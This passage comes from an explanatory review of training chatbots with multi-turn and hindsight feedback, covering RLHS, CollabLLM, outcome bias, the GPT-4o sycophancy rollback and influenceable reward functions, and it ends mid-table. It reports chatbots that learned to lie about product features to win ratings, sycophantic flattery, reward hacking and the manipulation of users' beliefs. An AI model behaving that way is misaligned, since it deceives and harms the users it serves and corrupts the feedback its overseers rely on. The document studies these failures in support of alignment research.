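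But the limit also discards most of what continuous rating could reveal about a long run, because the method never directly compares what an agent did in the first minute with what it did in the ninth. It turns the continuous scores back into comparisons of short clips, much like those Christiano and colleagues collected in 2017.

Continuous rating has another drawback in conversations. Bodigutla and colleagues point out in their first paper that asking users for feedback while they talk to an assistant is intrusive and makes them less satisfied.

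### Training on preferences between whole conversations

Standard preference data contain little information about whole conversations. *MUSIC* (2025) describes one typical collection as mostly single-turn pairs, plus pairs of longer conversations that differ only in the final turn. It adds about 31,000 pairs meant to teach a reward model to judge longer conversations.

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) train on comparisons between two complete conversations that start from the same prompt. They argue that rating each turn can be misleading because the value of a reply depends on what follows. A seller's high opening price may look like a mistake but be part of a plan that ends in a better sale.

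The training algorithm still has to decide which replies to encourage. Shani and colleagues give each reply a value that depends on how the rest of the conversation is likely to go:

value of a reply = chance that the finished conversation wins its comparison − penalty for drifting from the original model

The chance is an average over the ways the conversation could continue. The opposing conversation starts from the beginning, so it may take a different route. Suppose a travel agent can either ask whether a ticket must be refundable or immediately propose an itinerary. If conversations that continue from the question win 70% of comparisons, those that continue from the itinerary win 45%, and the penalties are similar, training favors the question.

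During training, the model competes against itself. Shani and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, this process settles on a model that no alternative would beat more than half the time, once the penalty is included. Their proof doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption that every conversation has a hidden score.

One experiment used simulated lessons between a teacher and a student, with preferences based on written principles about effective learning. The method did better than training on single turns or first fitting a reward model to comparisons of whole conversations. In a simulated car dealership, it did about as well as training directly on the sale price, even though a comparison shows only which outcome was better, not by how much. These experiments support the algorithm, but they don't show how reliably people can compare long conversations.

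### Scoring a reply by simulating what comes next

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score single replies but base each score on possible continuations. At each turn, the procedure has four steps:

1. The chatbot writes several candidate replies.
2. For each candidate, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation with the chatbot. Wu and colleagues simulate three continuations of up to two further turns.
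3. A program scores each complete conversation and averages the three scores.
4. Training makes the candidates with higher averages more likely.

The simulated user has a goal that the chatbot can't see, such as a finished article to reproduce. Its instructions tell it to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes. The score of a conversation is

score = task success − length penalty + interactivity

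Task success depends on the final result, such as whether the code works. The length penalty grows with the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) but cannot exceed 1. A language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

In the coding and mathematics tasks, each token lowers the score by 0.0005 points. A successful conversation of 800 tokens with an interactivity score of 0.7 therefore scores 1 − 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.3. Suppose the travel agent's question leads to continuations that score 1.3, 1.1 and 0.6, while the immediate itinerary leads to 1.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are 1.0 and 0.5, so training favors the question, even though the itinerary sometimes scores well.

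The clearest evidence for looking ahead comes from a test on document editing. Wu and colleagues found that chatbots trained with one, two or three simulated further turns did better than chatbots trained with the same kinds of score but no simulated turns. Simulating two turns gave a good balance between performance and computation.

With simulated users, the best version solved 16.5% of the mathematics problems, compared with 12.5% for the original model when instructed to ask questions. On coding tasks, the figures were 13.0% and 11.0%. Wu and colleagues report that task performance improved by 18.5% on average, but this is relative to low starting scores.

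They also tested the chatbot with 201 crowdworkers, who each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with help from one of three assistants over at least eight turns. CollabLLM increased their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. About 57% of its users gave the finished document one of the top ratings, compared with 39% for the original model. The workers also rated the interaction every three turns. Ratings of the original model fell later in the conversation, while CollabLLM's rose.

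Some people complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. On a separate set of questions, training on the whole conversation raised the share of ambiguous cases in which the model asked for clarification from 16% to 53%. But it also lowered the share of clear questions the model answered directly from 90% to 72%. The workers gave their ratings as soon as they finished, so the study can't show whether the documents later served their purpose.

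### How realistic the simulated user has to be

Looking ahead helps only if the simulated user behaves enough like a real one. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compares several simulators with ordinary training on single replies, using the same judges, scoring rubric and algorithm. Training on single replies has an advantage in this comparison because it can start from real conversations, whereas a simulator generates everything after the first message.

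A chatbot trained with a sufficiently human-like simulator did better than the one trained on single replies, whichever simulated user the researchers tested it with. A chatbot trained with a role-playing language model matched or beat the single-reply chatbot only when the simulated user in the test was also a role-playing model. CollabLLM also used a role-playing model, so its study with real people is more persuasive than its results with simulated users.

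Training over many turns doesn't correct a faulty reward model. In the multi-turn experiments of *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the reward for the conversation was the average of those scores. The chatbot exploited the same weaknesses as in single-turn training. Although the training covered whole conversations, the reward model still scored each reply without any information about what came next.

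### The cost of judging the whole

Ratings of whole conversations are scarcer than ratings of single replies. In a study by Smith and colleagues, workers rated single replies and then the finished chat, and an hour of work produced about 94 ratings of replies but only 15 of whole chats. The whole-chat ratings also varied more between batches of the data.

The number of ratings can be misleading, though. In the same data, raters needed less time to show a statistically significant difference between two chatbots when they rated whole chats than when they rated individual replies. Averaging both kinds of rating reduced the time slightly further. One rating of a six-turn chat was therefore more informative than one rating of a reply, but this advantage may not hold for an agent's log of several hundred steps, which takes far longer to read.

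A preference between two complete ten-turn conversations also doesn't identify which of the twenty replies made the difference. CollabLLM reduces this problem by comparing candidate replies at the same point in a conversation, but each candidate can require six more simulated user messages and six more replies. *MIMESIS* (2026) combines rewards for complete conversations with notes on individual replies, which it derives from the simulated user's thoughts and reactions.

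Human labelers could do something similar by rating single replies after reading the whole conversation, as the Alexa annotators did. Each label still applies to one reply, but the labeler can take the user's reaction into account. This takes more reading time than a snapshot label, and it still doesn't reflect anything that happens after the conversation ends.

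## Rating before and after the consequences are known

An immediate rating is partly a forecast. A shopper who rates a chatbot's advice before the recommended television arrives has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and that guess depends heavily on what the chatbot said.

### The forecast in an immediate rating

Liang and colleagues express this idea by counting only what happens after the conversation. A user's utility is the sum of the rewards from that point on, with later rewards discounted:

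U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

When the conversation ends, the world is in some state s. For example, the television either has the feature the shopper needs or lacks it. The shopper is in a state of mind z, which includes their beliefs and determines what they buy. EU(s, z) is the utility they can expect if the world is in state s and they act on z. The researchers average this utility over the possible states in two ways:

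foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the user's beliefs, b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from a world model's beliefs, P(s | w)

A world model is a program that predicts what will happen, and w is the information it has. The user's state of mind appears in both formulas because it affects what they buy. In the foresight value, it also determines how well they expect the purchase to turn out. A chatbot can therefore raise the foresight value by making the user more optimistic, even if this leads to a worse purchase.

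Liang and colleagues' shopping task uses a simple rule for utility:

- Buying nothing is worth 0.
- Buying a product that lacks the required feature is worth −1.
- Buying a suitable product is worth the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

In one of their examples, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale has it. Suppose an honest chatbot admits this, while a dishonest one claims that the cheapest television is 8K and leaves the shopper 90% convinced.

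| Chatbot's reply | Shopper's choice | Foresight value | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of them is 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The cheapest one is 8K | Buys it | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | −1 |

If raters choose between these replies according to the Bradley-Terry formula, 69% will choose the lie before they know the outcome, and 73% will choose the honest reply once they know it.

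Shoppers might learn to discount a chatbot's promises. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted how much they relied on a model's advice after a few rounds, but they found out the right answer each time. The paper points out that feedback on financial, dietary or career advice may come late, which makes it hard to learn from.

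Developers could also ask raters to think further ahead. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) had people rate advice about self-discipline partly on its long-term benefit. But such ratings are still forecasts, and the paper acknowledges that they don't replace a safety evaluation.

### From advice to a hindsight rating

Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), lets the rater see a likely outcome first. In the shopping task, it has four steps:

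1. The chatbot answers a shopper's questions about three products. It can see a table of their features and prices, but the shopper can't.
2. The shopper, played by a second language model, buys one of the products or leaves.
3. A world model simulates the outcome, such as whether the product has the feature the shopper needed.
4. The simulated shopper, who now knows this outcome, compares the service at two shops and chooses the better one.

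These choices become ordinary preference labels. A developer can use them to train a reward model, or use direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the chatbot on the pairs without one. The researchers simulated outcomes because exposing real people to bad consequences would be costly and ethically difficult.

The experiments used two amounts of hindsight. With partial hindsight, shoppers learn about the product they bought but not the ones they passed over. With oracle hindsight, they learn about all the products.

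A developer also has to decide how far ahead to simulate. If the simulation covers N steps and the best possible reward exceeds the worst by R, the steps left out can change the difference between two conversations by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × R / (1 − γ)

With R at 1 and γ at 0.9, this limit is 9 with no simulation, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. With γ at 0.99, it is still about 60 after 50 steps, so consequences that arrive slowly need much longer simulations. The formula also depends on raters judging the outcomes they see correctly, apart from random mistakes.

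### Why a rough simulation can be enough

Simulated outcomes can stop a chatbot from benefiting when it inflates expectations, even if they are inaccurate, as long as they don't depend on what the chatbot said. Liang and colleagues suggest keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The prompt then includes which television the shopper bought but not how the chatbot described it, so praising the television can't improve its simulated performance.

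If the world model is right about a product's features 80% of the time, a shopper who buys an unsuitable television because of a lie has an average simulated utility of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6. The honest reply still has a higher utility, 0, and a more persuasive lie wouldn't change either number.

But training can still reward bad advice if the world model is poor. At 50% accuracy, the lie and the honest reply both score 0 on average, so training doesn't favor either. Below 50%, training favors a chatbot that persuades people to buy unsuitable televisions. Because the world model is independent of the chatbot, the chatbot can't make a given purchase look better, but it can still steer people toward purchases that the world model overrates.

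In the experiments, a weak world model was good enough. Liang and colleagues usually used Llama-3.1-70B, a fairly large open model, to simulate outcomes for a much smaller chatbot. When they used the chatbot's own model instead, average utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

Independence is harder to achieve if the system's output itself determines the outcome. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), one language model proposes AI experiments, and another predicts how much each would achieve. The predictions serve as rewards, which avoids having to run every experiment. The predictor has to read the proposal, so the first model might learn to write proposals that sound promising. *Position* suggests training a model to predict from an early part of a conversation how it will turn out, which carries a similar risk.

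An agent that acts for its user falls somewhere in between. In the trip example, a developer could give the world model the agent's bookings but leave out its polished report. Its input would then include the fact that the ticket was non-refundable, and the report's wording couldn't affect the simulated outcome.

Even seeing what actually happened may not reveal everything a chatbot got wrong. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a shopper wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models have them, one for $950 and one for $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model was suitable. The shopper bought it, got the right racks and saw no reason to complain, but the utility was only 770/950, or 0.81. Oracle hindsight would have revealed the cheaper model. Outside a simulation, people rarely learn how the options they rejected would have turned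 out.

### Results with simulated shoppers

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on 10,000 comparisons for each kind of task and tested them on 1,200 new cases. The table gives average results for a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B and trained with PPO. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, large world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
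| Partial hindsight, chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only unsuitable purchases have a negative utility, and none scores below −1. An average of −0.71 therefore means at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Yet they were almost perfectly satisfied right after the conversation. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while utility fell.

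DPO with immediate ratings did less damage, with a utility of −0.51. PPO keeps generating new replies and adjusting them to score better, so this result is consistent with the idea that optimizing harder against a flawed label widens the gap. But the two algorithms differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause. When chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses, training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight improved utility in both tasks.

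The effects extended somewhat beyond shopping. The original Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 accuracy on questions from TrustLLM, a set of tests that check, among other things, whether models make things up. Training on immediate shopping ratings changed this to 0.43, and training with hindsight raised it to 0.50.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a follow-up marketplace experiment. The researchers used a language model to classify the chatbot's claims about a product feature as positive, negative or uncertain, then compared the claims with the facts. They concluded that RLHF can make a chatbot more likely to make claims without regard for their truth.

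### Results with real shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and assigned 20 to each of ten shopping scenarios. Half of each group used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained with partial hindsight. Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO.

Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a list of products with hidden features. They could ask a chatbot about the feature or prices, or decide whether to buy. The chatbot gave pre-generated answers. After deciding, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, while people who had bought nothing received no new information. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

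| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The regret rate reflects buyers' decisions to keep or return the product, so it measures regret in the everyday sense.

A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between these chatbots, even though their hindsight ratings differed by more than a full point. People's first ratings correlated significantly with their true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings. This is presumably because people using the hindsight-trained chatbot had more accurate information when they gave their first rating.

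This is good evidence that a system can make immediate ratings misleading when people rely on it for the facts. The effect appeared in real people even though both chatbots had learned from simulated people.

The study is weaker evidence about the passage of time. It took about five minutes, and the "hindsight" was a single fact in the product table, so a labeler with access to that table could have caught the lie before the first rating. Hindsight has a clearer advantage when nobody can know the answer yet, as with a conference that moves three weeks later, but the study didn't test this. The participants were also working from an assigned requirement, not choosing a television for their own home.

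### Simulated people and slower outcomes

The training labels came from a language model, so their value depends on whether its judgments match people's. Liang and colleagues checked this with ten scenarios and 30 people per scenario. In all ten, the model agreed with the majority about which shop was better, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small test, though, because a model that agreed with majorities only 75% of the time would still agree with all ten about 6% of the time. A majority vote also hides disagreement between individuals.

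Predicting individuals is much harder. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gave a language model some of a buyer's choices between descriptions and asked it to predict the rest. The model was right 61.6% of the time, which the researchers considered too low for it to replace people. Their task depended on personal taste, whereas Liang and colleagues' shoppers each had a requirement that a product either met or didn't.

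Other researchers have found problems with simulated decisions and beliefs:

- *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce people's biased choices after a conversation. Open models showed limited ability to do so.
- *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) asked models to play students with a specific misconception. When they received feedback, they tended to abandon the misconception and solve the problem again, even if the feedback didn't address their mistake.

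A simulated patient might recognize a false medical claim that would fool a real patient, and the simulation would then understate the harm. This might matter less for shopping, because a simulated shopper can't see the product table and has little choice but to believe the chatbot.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex events with several stages may need simulations that adapt to the situation, and that people can value the same outcome differently. Their utility rule avoids both difficulties because each case has one purchase and one requirement.

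Collecting real outcomes would remove the need to simulate them. *Position* proposes asking users who opt in to report back days or weeks later. It would use their reports first to evaluate systems and then, if the reports prove valid, to train them. It acknowledges that the reports can be sparse and biased, and that collecting them could intrude on privacy.

### Good decisions with bad results

Knowing the outcome can also make a rater less fair. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to judge medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man can't work because of a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. Some cases differed only in whether the operation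 succeeded.

The students already knew the risk the doctor faced, so the outcome gave them no new information about the quality of this decision. They still rated it 0.85 on average if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said they shouldn't, but the outcome had influenced those seven too. This tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the result adds no relevant information, is called outcome bias.

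In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people. Each person read only one version, so nobody could compare a success with a failure.

| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor, original study | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient, original study | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Doctor, replication | 1.81 | 0.45 |
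| Patient, replication | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The differences in the replication are large, at 1.10 standard deviations for the doctor and 0.77 for the patient. Only 44 participants said outcomes shouldn't count, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). Most of the others thought outcomes should count, so telling raters to follow their own standards wouldn't remove the effect. Every participant learned the outcome, so we can't tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

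*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, found a similar gap. The average rating was 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure, and in a later round the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. The two versions also seem to have given different risks of death, 8% for the operation that succeeded and 2% for the one that failed, so people may have given the safer decision the lower rating.

Baron and Hershey also found the bias in a decision about money, where hidden medical details couldn't explain it. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even when he took the $200, the result of the gamble affected their ratings of his decision, which were 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won.

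Another of their experiments is closer to choosing between AI agents. Students read about a classmate who drew two cards for them both, and each red card won them $20. The classmate could draw from an ordinary deck, in which half the cards were red, or from a mystery deck with an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate tried the mystery deck first, put the card back and switched to the ordinary deck.

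Switching was a mistake after a red first card, which suggested that the mystery deck had plenty of red cards, but sensible after a black one. The classmate who lost both times had therefore decided better than the one who won both times. But of the 29 students who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let the classmate decide again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 less. A developer who compares agents on a few hindsight ratings could likewise keep a lucky agent over one that makes better decisions.

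Knowing the outcome also makes people overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand, a hindsight bias that Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. Baron and Hershey stated the odds in their cases to separate this from outcome bias, but a labeler reading an agent's log would often be exposed to both. Using a model judge may not help. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites work in which language models comparing patients' medical histories shifted their judgments in a similar way once they knew the outcome.

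### Luck in the training data

If every rating equaled the value of the outcome, luck would average out over enough runs. But comparisons record only which outcome was better, not by how much. Suppose a non-refundable ticket saves $100 on nine trips out of ten, but on the tenth, plans change and it costs an extra $2,000. On average, it loses 0.1 × 2,000 − 0.9 × 100 = $110 per trip. Raters who see only one outcome for each ticket would still prefer the non-refundable one 90% of the time, and more of these labels would make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer. Comparisons of clips can similarly fail to show whether a gamble is worthwhile.

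The problem barely arises in Liang and colleagues' shopping task. The chatbot could see which products were suitable, so an unsuitable purchase was usually evidence of bad advice. Their results therefore don't show how well hindsight training works when good decisions often turn out badly.

### What a fair rater should see

Baron and Hershey distinguish facts known only to the decision-maker, facts known only to the judge, and facts known to both. A fair judge should know everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, and shouldn't hold the decision-maker responsible for facts that emerged later.

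For an agent, this means showing the rater what the agent had read, which options it had, what it told the user and what it could easily have checked, because failing to check can be a mistake. Suppose the organizers' website had described the conference dates as provisional. An agent that read this and bought a non-refundable ticket without asking made a poor decision, even if the dates held. If there was no such warning, the later change of dates was bad luck. The agent may still deserve blame for spending the money without approval, but it would deserve the same blame if the dates had held.

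Outcomes are still useful when the rater can't see everything. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is reasonable evidence of a bad decision when little else is known, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive the judge. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that invents product features. Outcomes from many similar cases can also show the true odds, such as how often conferences move.

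One way to separate these judgments is to ask for two ratings. The rater first judges the decision from the record the agent had at the time, then sees the outcome and rates it. If the outcome shows that the agent made a false statement or ignored a warning, the rater can correct the first rating and cite that evidence. There is some support for this order. Aiyer and colleagues describe an earlier study in which drawing attention to decision-makers' intentions before people judged them reduced outcome bias.

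A developer can also simulate the same purchase many times and show the rater all the results, whereas real hindsight shows only one outcome. A rater who sees the ticket save $100 in 18 simulated trips and lose $2,000 in two others can weigh the risk directly. For this use, the simulated odds do have to be roughly right, because a world model in which conferences never move would make the non-refundable ticket look like the better choice every time.

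## What users approve now and what they endorse later

A hindsight rating corrects an early mistake only if the rater recognizes the mistake. In Liang and colleagues' shopping study, the researchers told buyers whether the product met their requirement. Nobody tells the users of a deployed chatbot how its advice turned out. They click a thumbs up or thumbs down and learn the outcome from their own experience, if at all.

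### Ratings of Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied such ratings for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could undermine a user's own judgment, which they call disempowerment potential. It takes three forms:

- Reality distortion: the chatbot confirms doubtful beliefs, such as a suspicion that relatives and government agents are following the user.
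- Value judgment distortion: the user asks the chatbot who is right or wrong and accepts its verdict.
- Action distortion: the chatbot makes personal decisions for the user, or writes messages that the user sends unchanged.

To protect users' privacy, the study used language models to classify the conversations on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of the classifications were within one level of a human label. This is a loose test, because always answering "mild" would miss by more than one level only on the severe cases.

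Of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% showed severe potential for reality distortion, and severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs up in flagged conversations with the share across all the rated interactions. They also looked for signs in the transcripts that the harm had actually happened.

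| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions | Above the baseline |
| The user had adopted a false belief | Above the baseline |
| The user had made a value judgment that wasn't their own | Well below the baseline |
| The user had acted against their own values | Well below the baseline |

People who had acted on Claude's advice often voiced regret. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then returned to the conversation to say "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". People who had adopted conspiracy theories also took serious steps, such as ending relationships or preparing public announcements, but most still believed the theory.

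Delaying the rating would therefore help with the regretted message. It would do little for the false belief, because the user doesn't connect the damage with the advice. Some of these users treated every new event as further proof of their theories, so a later rating might be even more favorable.

However, the researchers used expressions of regret to help identify distorted actions and expressions of gratitude, such as "you've opened my eyes", to help identify adopted beliefs. The ratings would probably differ between these groups even if time had no effect. The result shows that people can approve of a conversation that misled them, but not how many people who follow bad advice eventually notice. The count also leaves out anyone who regretted a message but never told Claude.

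Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that each rating applied to a whole conversation, and that they couldn't see how the same user would have rated a different reply. People who choose to rate conversations may be unusual. The pattern appeared in every subject area, so topic doesn't explain it, but people seeking reassurance may be more generous raters.

### What a preference model selects

Developers don't have to train on raw thumbs. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is another name for a reward model, that had learned to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. The test had four steps:

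1. A language model wrote 3,600 conversations that ended with a risky request, such as a claim to confirm or a plea to be told what to do. The researchers kept the 360 that most often drew disempowering replies from another model.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of these.
3. A grading model marked which replies supported disempowerment.
4. The preference model chose its favorite from a small number of replies, then from larger numbers.

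Choosing from more replies selects more strongly for those the preference model scores highly. If it scored disempowering replies higher than others, their share would rise as the number of replies grew. The share neither clearly rose nor clearly fell. The raw ratings appeared to favor disempowering replies. This preference model did not, but it did not reliably filter them out either.

One example shows why the labels are hard to interpret. A user with a report due at five had not eaten by one in the afternoon and asked the chatbot to "just decide for me". One reply told the user to eat, take ten minutes off and then work for 45 minutes. Another gave similar advice but asked which option sounded more doable. The preference model scored the first reply 0.84 and the second −0.14. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap would mean a 73% chance that the first is preferred.

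Many people would agree with that choice, and the user had explicitly asked for it. Sharma and colleagues accept that high ratings may partly reflect a real desire to defer. They also found that the grader sometimes classified replies differently for no apparent reason, or only because one included a phrase such as "but you know best". The prompts were also artificial, and the researchers had chosen them to provoke the problem. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether preference models favor replies that do real harm.

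### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI did use thumbs ratings in training. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. This tendency to please users by agreeing with them is called sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, which measure things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory worked and used fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

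Changing how the signals are weighted can have this effect even if every signal stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid reply wins by 0.66 to 0.50. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply wins by 0.65 to 0.60.

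Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how much they used the model. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' approval and launched. The trial measured much the same kind of approval that training had rewarded, so it was poorly suited to revealing the problem.

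By Sunday, April 27, a few days of wider use and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. User feedback can therefore serve as a warning, although in this case it also helped cause the problem.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to block launches over behavioral concerns even when user trials look good. Measuring long-term satisfaction would still miss people who remain satisfied with a false belief.

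This is OpenAI's early account of its own mistake, and it includes no measurements. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI thinks several of them contributed to the mistake. The thumbs signal is a plausible partial cause, but the account doesn't isolate its effect.

### Advice that takes the user's side

An experiment can show how people would have reacted to a different reply. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested how readily 11 language models side with their users. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged the writer at fault in every post. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

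The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half used a sycophantic version and half a critical one.

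The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were with the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Question | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was I in the right? | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Would I apologize or make amends? | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Was the reply good? | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
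| Would I come back for similar advice? | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People in the imagined disputes also wrote a letter to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People thought less of the reply when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

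The sycophantic reply therefore received a better rating and also changed the opinion that rating was based on. Someone who now believes they were right has good reason, from their own point of view, to think the advice was good, and may sincerely give it the same rating a week later.

Cheng and colleagues did not test this, because they measured everything soon after a single interaction. They also left out a neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as approval. Without that comparison, some of the difference may come from the critical replies making people less sure of themselves. In the live chats, no outsider had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to stand firm.

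### Four weeks of daily conversations

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the person's own choice).

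Participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, but individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Time spent can serve as a sign of approval, like a thumbs up. The engaging voice had the highest average, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text.

The researchers estimated how daily time spent with a chatbot and the type of chatbot related to people's condition after four weeks, adjusting for their condition at the start. A positive number means more of what is listed in the left column.

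| Outcome | More time each day | Engaging voice instead of text |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Socializing with people | −0.05 | +0.03 (could be chance) |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | +0.10 | −0.11 |
| Compulsive or otherwise problematic use | +0.04 | −0.04 |

The people who used the chatbot most did worse on all four measures. The engaging voice version attracted the most use, yet its users did better than text users on three of those measures, though this advantage faded among heavy users. A developer who looked only at minutes of use couldn't tell whether the chatbot was helping or harming people.

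The two columns are also different kinds of evidence, because the researchers assigned the voice at random but people chose how long to talk. Someone going through a lonely month may turn to a chatbot more often. On average, both loneliness and socializing fell slightly during the study, but without a group that used no chatbot, Fang and colleagues can't rule out other causes for these declines, such as holidays or the season.

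Later measurements also require someone to decide how much each outcome matters before calling a result better or worse. For example, people assigned personal topics ended the month slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics.

### When the reward function changes

In all these studies, the researchers supplied a standard, such as accurate beliefs, willingness to apologize or less loneliness. The problem is harder if the only standard is what the user wants and the system can change that.

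*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant that maximizes her eventual satisfaction could learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging healthy habits. Her earlier self would be horrified by the result, but a hindsight rating would come from the later Alice, who is satisfied.

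The paper extends the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover such cases. An ordinary reward function gives an action one score in a given situation. In the extended model, the score also depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, so the same action may score differently later.

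In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who rates the next one at +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his natural state. Suppose doing nothing always scores 0 and the system acts five times.

| Whose judgment counts | Always show conspiracies | Do nothing | Recommended action |
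|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | 0 | Show them |
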